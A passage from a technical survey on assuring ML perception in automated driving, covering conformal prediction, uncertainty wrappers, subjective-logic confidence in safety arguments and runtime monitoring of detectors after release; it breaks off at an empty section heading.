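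Mondrian conformal prediction, which *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) uses, can remedy the first limit by giving a separate guarantee for each group of cases. The groups can depend on the true answer. For stop signs, the guarantee would be that at least 99% of them produce a prediction set that includes "stop". If the car stops whenever "stop" is in the set, this directly limits missed stop signs, unlike a wrapper's estimate of the chance of a wrong answer. However, the car will also make unnecessary stops.

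A prediction set that lists all 43 classes of sign always includes the right one, so it is valid but useless. *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?* points out that coverage holds with any score, but how small the sets are depends on choosing a good one. The car also needs a rule for sets with several answers. Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Confidence*, add a second threshold at which a vehicle's perception system abstains. With lidar, the sets contained the true answer more than 84.5% of the time. They could therefore miss it in up to 15.5% of cases, and the system would have to abstain in nearly all of those before a car could rely on the rest.

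Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues compared the two methods in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (2023). Wrappers gave the most reliable estimates for single answers, which conformal prediction was not designed to assess. For sets of answers, combining the two methods worked best, both for adapting set size to the difficulty of the image and for maintaining coverage in different conditions. A developer's choice should depend on what the car does with the output. A rule such as "slow down above 2%" needs an estimate for one answer, while a planner that can prepare for several possible signs can use a set.

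### Sub-claims for relying on the estimate

An assurance case that relies on a wrapper needs a sub-claim for each step between the image and the car's response.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A change that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate refers to the failure that matters | Definition of a wrong output and its link to the hazard | Another function starts to use the output |
| The car measures every factor correctly | Tests of the rain sensor and other instruments | A sensor ages or a supplier replaces it |
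| The calibration data represent each leaf in operation | Record of how the team sampled journeys and conditions | The mix of conditions within a leaf changes |
| The bounds have the stated confidence | Unseen data; number of independent signs or journeys; calculation | An update changes the network |
| The probability of use outside the domain is not too low | Location data and history of sign changes | Authorities redesign a sign |
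| The estimates are not overconfident where the car relies on them | Test on a third dataset, with results for each leaf | Any of the changes above |
| The threshold and response make the remaining risk tolerable | Hazard analysis and tests of the whole car | The car drives faster or in denser traffic |

A tree with eight levels of splits can have 256 leaves, each with its own bound. If each bound has 99.9% confidence, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 23%, and leaves with bounds below the car's threshold are more likely than others to have bounds that are too low by chance. Being 99.9% confident in all 256 bounds together requires about 99.9996% confidence in each, which raises the bound for the leaf with 10 errors in 2,000 images from 1.2% to 1.6%.

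Some shifts leave each of a wrapper's bounds valid. For example, if the car moves to a region where half the images are foggy instead of a tenth, a wrapper that splits on fog gives its higher estimate more often. In the same region, the conformal sets would contain the right sign 95.4% of the time instead of 99%, unless the team had calibrated foggy images separately.

A shift within a leaf is much more dangerous. Suppose the rain leaf covers both drizzle and downpours, with error rates of 0.2% and 6%. If 95% of its calibration images show drizzle, the average error rate is about 0.5%, as in the example. In a region where half the rain images show downpours, the leaf's error rate would be 3.1%, but the wrapper would still give 1.2%. Neither the GPS check nor the rain sensor would reveal the problem, because the car would be inside its operating domain and every instrument would be working.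 Splitting the leaf by rain intensity would solve the problem if the sensor measures intensity and the team has enough images of downpours.

A team can look for such weaknesses by testing estimates on data from elsewhere. netidee's *Benchmarking framerate of uncertainty estimation methods for object detction* does this for object detectors, using street scenes with artificial fog or rain and two large datasets from other sources. A poor result would show that the estimates are unreliable in those conditions, while a good result would support the assurance case only for similar shifts, because no benchmark is a sample of the changes that a particular car will meet.

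## A measured recall of 99.5%: correcting for doubts about the test

A test result can mislead if some labels are wrong or the test images do not represent the operating domain. Developers usually address such doubts in words, as in the pedestrian-detector arguments. In *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) instead try to calculate how much confidence a doubtful result justifies.

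In their example, which Burton and others used again in 2026, a detector passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, so its recall, the share of objects it finds, is 99.5%. The lower end of a 95% interval for recall must be at least 98%. The test is in doubt because the team checks 1,000 of the labels and finds three wrong, and because the data supplier claims that the data are 99.5% representative but gives no evidence.

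### From counts to an opinion

The calculation uses subjective logic, a formal system associated with the computer scientist Audun Jøsang. It represents what someone thinks about a statement as an opinion with three parts: belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which add up to one. After r successes and s failures, the opinion is

b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

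The 2 is a conventional weight for ignorance before the test. Uncertainty is 1 with no tests and about 0.02 after a hundred. For the detector, 39,800 successes and 200 failures give a belief of 0.99495, a disbelief of 0.00500 and an uncertainty of 0.00005.

A fourth number, the base rate a, sets the share of the uncertainty that counts as success and is usually 0.5. The expected recall is b + a · u, which comes to 99.50%.

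Each opinion corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible value of recall is. Its two parameters are

α = r + 2a and β = s + 2(1 − a).

Here α is 39,801 and β is 201, and the middle 95% of the curve lies between 99.43% and 99.56%. If the counts were the only evidence, the detector would pass easily.

### Discounting the result

To include the doubts, the team needs a rule for combining opinions. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, use one called trust discounting. One opinion (b₁, d₁, u₁) is about the detector, and a second (b₂, d₂, u₂) is about whether the evidence for the first is trustworthy. The combined opinion is

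b = b₂ · b₁

d = b₂ · d₁

u = d₂ + u₂ + b₂ · u₁.

The rule weights the test result by how much the team trusts it and assigns the remaining weight to uncertainty. A wrong label therefore adds to the uncertainty about the detector instead of counting as a miss.

The label check gives 997 successes and 3 failures, so b₂ is 0.9950. The supplier's figure does not come with a count, so someone has to decide what opinion it represents. A belief of 0.99 with an uncertainty of 0.01 has an expected value of 99.5%, and using it reproduces the expected recall of 98.76% that Burton, Herd and Zacchi report.

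| Evidence included | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall | Lower end of 95% interval | Equivalent number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test counts | 0.99495 | 0.00500 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 40,000 |
| Plus the label check | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 99.25% | 98.2% | 395 |
| Plus the supplier's statement | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% | 96.3% | 131 |

The expected recall is still above 98%, but the lower end of the interval is not, so the claim fails. Multiplying the three rates, 0.995 × 0.997 × 0.995, gives 98.7%, which is close to the expected value. But this figure has no interval and would have made the detector appear to pass.

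### Why more tests would not help

The last column of the table shows how many tests free of these doubts would leave the same uncertainty. After both discounts, the 40,000 tests are equivalent to 131 such tests. Testing more images would barely reduce the uncertainty, because nearly all of what remains comes from the data. Even if a detector never missed in an unlimited number of tests, the lower end of its estimated recall would be only 97.3%, so no detector could meet the requirement with this evidence.

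Checking all 40,000 labels would not be enough either. If the team corrected every error and the count of misses stayed the same, the lower end would rise only to 97.2%. To reach 98%, the team has to reduce the doubt about representativeness from 1% to about 0.1%.

The size of the discount is harder to defend than its direction. If 0.3% of the labels are wrong, they can hide misses in at most 0.3% of the images, but the rule has the same effect as shrinking the test by 99%. The stop-sign argument of Kläs and colleagues adds up worst cases instead. Here, that gives upper bounds of 0.57% for misses and 0.87% for wrong labels, with 95% confidence that both hold. If the supplier's figure means that the test fails to represent 0.5% of real inputs, and the detector misses all of those, the total is 1.94%, so recall is at least 98.06% and the claim passes.

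The margin is tiny, however. If the test failed to represent 0.6% of inputs, the claim would fail by this method too. Whether the claim passes therefore depends on a number that the supplier has not supported, and no formula can replace that support. An analyst who gave the statement no credit would assign it an uncertainty of 1. The combined opinion would then also be completely uncertain, and the expected recall would be 50%.

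### A study of calibration

Herd and Burton applied the same rule to a real network, which they trained on a public set of German traffic signs. They measured its recall on construction signs, at which an automated car on a motorway hands control back to the driver. The network recognised 470 of 480, a recall of 98%. From these counts alone, they calculated a 95% interval of 95.6% to 99.1%.

They then discounted the result for calibration, using the Brier score as the measure of disbelief. The network was well calibrated, with a score of 0.004 for these signs, but the interval still widened to between 94% and 99.4%. Fraunhofer IKS's *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, a summary of the study for general readers, puts the lower end at about 95%. The difference may come from a slip in the original paper, which gives the calibration opinion an uncertainty of 0.0002 where its own formula gives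 0.004. Using 0.0002 puts the lower end at roughly 95%, while 0.004 puts it at roughly 94%.

A second discount, based on how many combinations of road and weather conditions the dataset covers, had a much larger effect. With 99% coverage the lower end fell to 91%, and with 90% coverage it fell to 70%. Many real datasets cover less than that, so a developer who applied this discount strictly could hardly ever claim high recall.

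The calculation should account for wrong labels, which can make the team count a miss as a success, but not for poor calibration. A sign that the network recognises counts as recognised whether the network assigns it a probability of 60% or 99%. Herd and Burton argue that bad calibration can lead to misclassifications, but the test has already counted those. The ten missed signs also raise the Brier score, so by including it, the calculation partly penalises the network twice for the same errors. If the car acts on the stated probabilities, calibration matters and needs its own requirement.

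### Counter-claims in the argument

The supplier's statement that "the data might not be representative" is a weak point partly because it is too vague to check. A defeater is more useful when it is specific enough to be right or wrong.

GSN has an extension for arguments of this kind, which engineers call dialectic. A counter-claim is an ordinary goal connected to the element it disputes by an arrow that means "challenges". Counter-evidence supports the counter-claim just as evidence supports any other goal. If the challenge succeeds, the developer marks the disputed element as defeated and has to repair the argument. Three invented examples show where the recall claim could be challenged.

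| Counter-claim | What it challenges | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The test has too few night images | The inference from the test to the road | Fleet records of when cars drive |
| The 1,000 checked labels are not a random sample | The evidence about labels | A log showing that all of them came from one city |
| The detector misses one kind of object altogether | The claim itself | Repeated misses of the same kind in trial drives |

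Suppose 2,000 of the 40,000 test images show night scenes, and these contain half of the 200 misses. The miss rate is then 5% at night and 0.26% by day. If fleet records show that 20% of real encounters happen at night, the first counter-claim is correct. The sub-goal that the images represent the operating domain is false, and the developer has to withdraw it. But the team can now weight the results by the true proportions:

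0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 0.26% = 1.21%.

Recall is 98.8%, with a lower end of about 98.6%, so the claim holds in a corrected form. For a fleet that encounters 40% of these objects at night, recall would be 97.8% and the claim would not hold. A general discount for representativeness could not have shown this difference between the two fleets.

This works only for doubts that someone thinks of, and the developer has little incentive to look for them. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) therefore presents the search for defeaters as a defence against confirmation bias, which the Nimrod safety case made notorious. Some engineers go further and build the whole case by eliminating reasons why the top claim could be false.

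Herd and Burton describe a method by Goodenough and colleagues in which a claim with five defeaters, three of them eliminated, has a confidence of 3/5. They stress that this does not mean 60%. The score would also be a poor measure of progress, since a team could raise it to 4/6 just by splitting one of the eliminated defeaters into two.

Subjective logic lets an argument include defeaters that are only partly convincing, which can reduce confidence in a claim without cancelling it. *Integrating defeaters into Subjective Logic-based quantitative assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) formalises defeaters and shows how belief, disbelief and uncertainty pass through an argument that contains them. The team still has to decide how well supported each defeater is.

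### The case against numbers

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether to put a number on confidence in an argument. The most thorough criticism is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016). They examined twelve techniques, including one that uses the same division into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For each, they tried to reproduce the published example, then looked for a case, usually a variant of that example, in which the technique gave an implausible answer. They found such cases for nine of the twelve. Only two of the techniques had been assessed empirically at all.

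Graydon and Holloway mainly object that researchers offer too little evidence that their techniques work. Researchers typically propose a technique, apply it to a small argument and show that the answer looks reasonable. This is little evidence that the technique will give a reasonable answer for the next argument, and a single bad answer is enough to show that an assessor cannot rely on it in every case. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect technique might still do better on average than the alternatives, but they point out that only controlled experiments or historical studies could establish this. They want such validation before anyone uses these numbers to decide whether a critical system may enter service.

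A later paper provides an example of the problem. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, assess a network that recognises construction signs, on the assumption that the camera is working within its specified conditions. From a judgement that this is "very likely true with high confidence", they derive an expected value of 91.1% for the assumption. If it holds, the expected value for the network meeting its requirement is 97.9%. They have no information about what happens otherwise, which gives 50%. By the law of total probability, the result should be

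0.911 × 97.9% + 0.089 × 50% = 93.6%.

Their rule, which they describe as a translation of this law into subjective logic, gives an expected value of 98%, as high as if the camera assumption were certain. The published figures imply that the rule used a base rate of about 0.98 for the result instead of 0.5, and so counted almost everything unknown as success. The lower end of their interval, 89.6%, is a better guide, but a manager who saw only the expected value would be badly misled.

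The example also assigns a belief of 0.977 to the claim that the network classifies every construction sign correctly. That claim is false, because the network missed 10 of 510. The counts support a claim about how often the network is right, and confidence in that claim is separate from the rate itself. The 99.5% recall example also mixes up the rate and the confidence. If the labels and the sample were perfect, 200 misses in 40,000 tests would justify almost 100% confidence, rather than 99.5%, that recall exceeds 98%.

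Herd and colleagues concede in the same paper, citing Graydon and Holloway, that no formalism can by itself guarantee the confidence it computes.

### Assurance 2.0: logic first, numbers last

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed a method called Assurance 2.0, reply to the critique in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025). The argument must first be logically sound. Reviewers then look for defeaters, and the developer has to refute each one or show that it poses negligible risk. Only an argument that has passed both stages is given a confidence score, so a high score in one branch cannot hide a logical gap in another.

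They also distinguish a probability stated in a claim, such as "recall is at least 98%", from confidence that the claim is true. This removes the ambiguity in the recall example.

Bloomfield and Rushby's two earlier ways of calculating confidence were unsatisfactory because large arguments always scored badly, whatever their structure. One multiplied the confidence in all the sub-claims, and the other, more cautious, added up the doubts. With fifty independent pieces of evidence at 99% confidence each, the first gives an overall confidence of 61% and the second 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use.

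In the new method, the calculation depends on why a claim has several sub-claims. Suppose there are two, with confidence of 95% and 90%. If the claim needs both, confidence in it is at least 85%, even if the doubts about the two are related. If either would be enough, confidence is at least 95%, and it rises to 99.5% if the doubts are independent. An argument that uses a proof and a test to address the same concern should therefore score higher than one that relies on the test alone, but simply multiplying the two confidence values would make it score lower.

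Each step can also have a side-claim, a condition that must hold for the reasoning to be valid. Confidence in a claim that rests on evidence is the probability of the claim given the evidence, multiplied by confidence in the side-claim. In the recall example, the side-claim is that the labels are good enough and the images are representative. Since the test leaves little doubt about recall on images like these, confidence in the claim is almost equal to confidence in the side-claim.

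Bloomfield and Rushby judge evidence, such as the supplier's statement, by how much more probable it is if the claim is true than if it is false. A supplier has a commercial reason to call its data representative whether or not it is. If suppliers would say so about 95% of representative datasets and 80% of unrepresentative ones, the statement raises an initial confidence of 50% to only 54%, so treating it as a belief of 0.99 was far too generous.

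Bloomfield and Rushby report that none of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples affects the new method. This is an advance on the older techniques, but not the validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Nobody has yet shown that systems with a calculated confidence of 95% are safe more often than systems with 80%. A study to show this would need many finished cases and a reliable record of which systems proved unsafe, but serious accidents are rare.

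Avoiding numbers also has risks. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, before which officials understood "fair chance" in different ways. As an example of the opposite risk, they cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. Readers of a safety case can likewise interpret "high confidence" differently, or rely on a figure such as 98.76% despite serious concerns.

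### Opinions for every step of the argument

In May 2026, Herd and colleagues proposed rules for calculating confidence across a whole GSN diagram. Every arrow in the diagram gets two opinions, one for how credible the conclusion is if the premise is true and one for how credible it is if the premise is false. An assessor can challenge each opinion individually, just as they can challenge evidence. This addresses part of the criticism, that the important judgements are hidden inside the formulas, though Herd and colleagues do not claim to settle the dispute.

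In the demonstration, each step of the argument has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when its premise is true. Even if all the evidence is certain, the top goal has a belief of only 0.86, and the remaining 0.14 is uncertainty. This uncertainty comes entirely from the reasoning, so better tests could not remove it. With weaker evidence, belief falls to 0.74, with 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. Developers can change one input at a time to find which part of the argument limits the result.

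But the inputs are invented, so the demonstration is another single plausible example, the kind Graydon and Holloway considered insufficient. Herd and colleagues admit that their rules for combining evidence often assume the pieces of evidence are independent when they are not, for example when several metrics come from the same dataset. Experts also have to supply more opinions as the argument grows. Few practitioners have adopted such methods, mainly because they require more work and come with too little guidance.

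### Three values instead of a percentage

Hafver and McGeorge work at DNV, which certifies ships and industrial equipment. Their 2025 paper with colleagues, *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, classifies claims as true, false or uncertain instead of using percentages. A claim counts as true or false only if the evidence points clearly in one direction, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and the method is sound. If the justification for a step is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain, however good the supporting evidence is.

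Their example is a program that looks for cracks in photographs. They accept a test as strong evidence that the program finds about as many cracks as human experts who examine the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks when they inspect the structure in person. Nobody has ruled this out, so the claim that the program is as good as a physical inspection would remain uncertain even after a larger test on photographs.

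In the recall example, the supplier's statement fails on source, because the supplier has a conflict of interest, and on method, because it does not describe one. The claim that the detector meets the 98% requirement is therefore uncertain. Using subjective logic also leads to rejecting the claim, but it produces a figure of 98.76%, which looks far more exact than the evidence behind it. Hafver and colleagues warn against this false precision. They note that a team could turn their rule into a probability calculation to see which doubts matter most, but advise against it.

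That advice is too strict for planning. A team with a limited budget needs to know where to start, but with three values, a claim that depends on one minor open question looks the same as a claim with no support. The discount calculation shows that, on any plausible reading of the supplier's figure, more test images would waste money and evidence of representativeness is the priority. The three-valued verdict is safer for deciding whether the detector may go on the road, because it requires the developer to resolve the doubt instead of just including it in a percentage. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested their method on a real case either.

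## Automated valet parking and field data: keeping the case valid in use

An assurance case that justified a detector's release can become invalid even if nobody changes the detector. BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives several reasons. The developers may have overlooked a hazardous situation, or conditions on the road may differ from what they assumed. Hazardous situations may also become more or less frequent, possibly because of the automated cars themselves. For example, pedestrians who learn that these cars always stop may step into the road more often.

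Some assumptions can fail within minutes. The University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation*, part of its guidance on robots and autonomous systems, gives the example of a camera that needs a minimum level of light. If the case depends on that level, something has to measure the light while the system runs.

### What clause 14 requires after release

Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the period when the system is in use. Its topics include field data collection, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, technical safety measures, and guidance to prevent misuse. It also covers the evaluation of risks found in the field, countermeasures, and the retraining and re-approval of the component. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, developers need defined processes for monitoring and for responding to unacceptable risks,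 and must have any modified system re-approved before it returns to the road.

Much of this work has to start before release, because a car that stores no images cannot later supply evidence about what its detector missed. Hawkins lists a binding requirement to identify, during development, the AI safety requirements that will support safety measures in operation. But Hawkins's traffic-sign example ends with verification and validation, so it gives developers no worked example of clause 14. Few developers seem to have reached that clause. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed twelve industry professionals for *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* and found that organisations mostly lack formal procedures for conforming to ISO/PAS 8800.

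*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) quotes guidance that an applicant for approval should define "metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods" for monitoring whether design assumptions hold. In the stop-sign case, one metric could be the share of stop-sign images from outside the operating domain. The argument assumed a share of 0.0005, so the developer might check the actual share every month and reopen the argument if it exceeds 0.0004. BMW's framework includes a harsher response, which is to shut the system down immediately in any region or on any stretch of road where unexpected incidents cluster.

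### Valet parking: confidence that changes with the weather

In automated valet parking, the driver leaves the car at a drop-off point, and the car drives to a free space and parks. It brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle within a critical distance. The safety requirement is that a moving car must not collide with a pedestrian. An earlier safety case for such a system did not quantify confidence in its claims. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes calculating this confidence continuously while the car drives.

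The analysis begins with a hazard, such as failing to detect an object, and lists the events that lead to it and follow from it. It then links each event to conditions in the operating domain. Fog, rain, light, the sun's angle and the car's speed affect detection, while a wet or sandy surface affects braking. Each condition has measurable limits. For example, heavy rain starts at 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the worst class of fog means visibility below 60 metres. A fault tree records how the events combine.

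Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance then turn the fault tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables, each with a table showing how its probabilities depend on the variables that influence it. They add variables for the completeness of the data, the uncertainty of the model and the adequacy of the tests. To measure model uncertainty, they run the detector repeatedly with random parts switched off and see how much its outputs vary. The results inform three pieces of evidence in the safety case's GSN diagram, which cover data, robustness and testing. When the car's sensors detect rain, the network recalculates the probability that each piece of evidence is trustworthy.

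A simplified, invented example shows the calculation. Experts judge that the evidence is trustworthy with a probability of 97% when conditions suit the detector and 65% when they do not. They also judge that conditions suit it 95% of the time in clear weather and 40% of the time in heavy rain. Confidence in clear weather is

0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 65% = 95%,

and in heavy rain it is 78%. If another expert put the 40% at 60%, confidence in heavy rain would be 84%. With a threshold of 80%, the choice of expert would decide whether the car keeps driving.

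Rain can change how well a dataset collected last year supports a claim about the present. The confidence figure therefore combines output uncertainty with assurance uncertainty. This figure is acceptable for deciding whether to slow down, but it is less helpful to an engineer, who needs to know whether the uncertainty comes from the network's output for the image or from tests that included too little rain.

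The researchers tried the method in the CARLA simulator, where a script changed the weather as the car drove and the network updated its confidence. They show that the calculation runs, but they do not report how often the detector was right at each level of confidence, so a developer has no reason to trust a figure of 78%.

Two of the inputs also look unreliable. The first is the score for data completeness, which is the number of times relevant scenarios appear divided by the number of samples. A dataset in which 900 of 1,000 images show the same pedestrian in the same rain would score 0.9, although it contains almost no variety. The second is a set of limits that a decision tree learned from simulation. In the same fog and sun, one of its rules places the car inside the operating domain when the car's lights are at or below 60.48 lux and outside when they are brighter. In another pair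 of rules, one places a car driving at 60 km/h in moderate rain inside the domain and the other places it outside. An expert should review such rules before a safety case relies on them.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance do not specify how low confidence may fall before the car must act. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* gives an example of such a requirement for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. The car calculates its confidence that it is on such a road at least five times a second. If the figure falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds. The threshold is illustrative, and the paper suggests raising it to 0.85 if tests show too much risk.

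### Updating confidence from violations

The valet-parking method responds to the car's surroundings but not to the detector's mistakes. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) use those mistakes in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, by attaching safety performance indicators to claims in the argument. Under the standard UL 4600, an indicator is a measured value with a threshold, and crossing the threshold counts as evidence against the claim. Lagging indicators measure harm and failures that have already happened, such as accidents. Leading indicators give earlier warning, for example by counting outputs with low confidence.

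Their example is a detector for traffic cones at motorway construction sites. Before release it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. In subjective logic, which splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, these counts give a belief of 0.956. The researchers then increase the uncertainty to allow for doubts about the dataset.

In operation, a monitor checks each camera frame and records a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the method updates the claim by adding the new successes and failures to the existing evidence, then moving some of the belief to disbelief as a penalty, in proportion to the evidence of violations. The following figures are invented. They assume that three violations in ten frames, which give the indicator a disbelief of 3/12, move a quarter of the belief to disbelief.

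| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before operation | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| After ten frames without a violation | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| After ten more frames with three violations, before the penalty | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After the penalty | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

An ordinary Bayesian update would stop at the third row. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues depart from it so that a violation has an immediate effect and good behaviour restores confidence slowly. In this example, belief returns to 0.90 after eleven clean groups of ten frames.

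Oddly, the penalty makes a detector with a long good record take far longer to recover from the same lapse than one with a short record. If the same three violations occurred after 1,000 clean groups instead of one, a quarter of the belief would again become disbelief, but that belief would now represent about 10,000 frames of evidence, and recovery would take about 1,500 clean groups. The result is useful as an alarm, but an assessor should not read it as the probability that the claim is true.

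The researchers ran several scenarios in CARLA. In one, the detector missed cones that were probably hidden behind others, and belief in the claim dropped and then slowly recovered. Belief rose in a scenario without violations. A short night drive left considerable uncertainty because it supplied little evidence. These results confirm that the update behaves as designed, but they do not establish that a given level of confidence corresponds to a given level of safety.

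The monitor's definition of success is also too generous. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, so confidence in its performance would keep rising. A frame with no cones also counts as a success, so an hour on a motorway without cones would make the detector look better. A developer could fix both faults by counting only frames that contain cones and setting the threshold close to the miss rate the claim allows. Even then, the method assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, and they are not when they show the same cones.

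### What a drop in confidence should trigger

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest different uses for fleet operators, engineers and regulators. A fleet operator could adjust the system's settings, exclude the scenario where the violations occurred or add human oversight. It could also escalate the matter when disbelief passes a fixed limit. Engineers could collect and label more data like the data that caused trouble, then retrain the model and release it in stages. Regulators would probably prefer periodic summaries and a record of each decision to a live stream of signals.

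One proposal is to act only when a drop persists for a minimum time or number of observations, so that the system doesn't switch back and forth. That makes sense for retraining, which takes weeks. It would be dangerous for the car's response, since a car that has just missed half the cones at a construction site should slow down at once. A developer therefore needs separate triggers for the car and the organisation.

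A drop also raises the question of what the fleet may do during the repair. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) requires that the argument never be invalid after deployment. The developer therefore needs a narrower claim ready to fall back on. If violations cluster at night, for example, the operator can restrict the function to daylight, for which the evidence still holds, until the team has repaired the rest of the argument.

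### Why a single failure rate misleads

Field data can also supply the failure rates the argument depends on. One way to collect them safely is shadow mode, in which the component runs in the car but its outputs do not affect the driving. Counting all successes and failures together, the simplest approach, can hide a serious weakness.

Suppose a pedestrian detector in shadow mode produces these results:

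| Situation | Pedestrians encountered | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 9,800 | 49 | 0.5% |
| Fog | 200 | 51 | 25.5% |
| Both | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |

The overall miss rate is 1.0%, with an upper bound of only 1.2% at 95% confidence, yet the detector misses one pedestrian in four in fog. More field data could make the overall rate more misleading. Another 90,000 encounters in clear weather, at the current clear-weather miss rate, would lower the overall rate to 0.55% without any improvement in the detector.

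*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore divides the operating domain into situations, each a combination of features such as rain, wind and time of day. For each situation, the method keeps a separate opinion about whether the component behaves safely and updates it from successes and failures. Another opinion describes how often each situation occurs. Combining the two kinds of opinion gives an overall estimate that reflects the uncertainty in both.

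The car's current situation may be uncertain. If the car estimates an 80% chance of fog and the detector misses someone, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for fog and 0.2 to the record for clear weather.

### What the CUBICS experiments found

The first experiment simulated eight situations with known failure rates. Over 5,000 cycles, the estimates moved from complete ignorance towards the true rates, but remained less certain for rare situations. In the second, Herd and colleagues trained a detector on BDD100K, a public collection of American driving images, and tested it on about 10,000 images labelled for objects, weather and time of day.

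| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

As in the invented example, the poor result in fog is not visible in the overall figure. Even in clear daylight, the detector's recall is far too low to be safe, though many of the people it missed may have been distant or partly hidden. CUBICS gives the same overall recall as a single count does, but with about 21 times the uncertainty, as if the evidence came from about 1,150 people instead of 24,650.

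The method gives 25.0% for fog instead of the measured 22.7% because it starts from an assumption of 50%. Starting from 10% would give 21.7%, and starting from 90% would give 28.3%. The starting assumption has much more influence when there is hardly any data. The test images contained only one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed, and CUBICS estimated the expected recall at 33%. That is more sensible than 0%, but it mostly reflects the starting assumption.

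Herd and colleagues place the foggy images among situations where recall seems adequate but needs more testing. This is too lenient. The detector found five people out of 22, so if the 22 are independent, its recall is at most 42% at 95% confidence. More data would give a better estimate, but a developer already has enough evidence to keep this detector out of fog at dawn and dusk.

A greater weakness is how observations are assigned to situations. In both experiments the situation came from the simulation or the labels, so the method never had to split an observation between situations. The researchers tested assignment errors separately by moving some clear-day results into other records. They conclude that such errors mainly reduce the benefit of separate records and do not lead to false precision. Their own counts suggest that false precision can occur in rare situations. If just 1% of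 the clear-day results were placed in the record for foggy dawns and dusks, the error would double expected recall there to 51% and reduce uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030.

CUBICS also assumes that the failure rate in each situation stays the same, and it never gives old evidence less weight. Suppose a detector has missed 1% of 10,000 pedestrians, and a worn lens then raises the miss rate to 5%. After another 1,000 encounters, the overall recorded rate would be only 1.4%. The cone monitor would react much sooner, so a developer might use it as the alarm and CUBICS for the long-term estimate. Giving recent observations more weight would also help, and Herd and colleagues list this as future work.

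Defining situations more finely makes it more plausible that the miss rate is constant within each one, but it requires more data. Ten features with two values each produce 1,024 situations. Showing a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 encounters without a miss in each situation, or about 306,000 in total if encounters are spread evenly. In practice, some combinations would hardly ever occur. Encounters in a situation that nobody defined, such as smoke from a forest fire, would not be recorded separately.

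### How the methods fit clause 14

| Activity in clause 14 | Valet parking | Runtime updates | CUBICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-evaluating the argument | Confidence in three pieces of evidence under present conditions | Confidence in any claim that has an indicator | Failure rates behind a claim, by situation |
| Collecting field data | Weather, light, road type and speed | Violations of indicators | Successes and failures, with the situation |
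| Evaluating field risk | Causes and consequences, but no field accident rate | Early warning, but no accident rate | How often failures occur, but not how severe they are |
| Countermeasures | No fixed response | Restrictions, oversight and retraining | Restrictions and further tests |
| Re-approval after changes | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Clause 14 requires a judgement about risk that none of the methods fully provides. Missing a pedestrian 70 metres away is usually less serious than missing one at 10 metres, but CUBICS counts them equally. The developer also has to consider how severe each failure is and how likely the rest of the car is to prevent harm.

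Re-approval also complicates the use of field evidence. If a team retrains its detector to cope with fog, the 9,800 encounters in clear weather were recorded with the old version. The new version may have become worse in clear weather, so adding the two versions' records together would be a mistake. The team can instead test the new version on stored images that were not used to train it, then run it in shadow mode before asking for approval.

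### Errors that nobody labels

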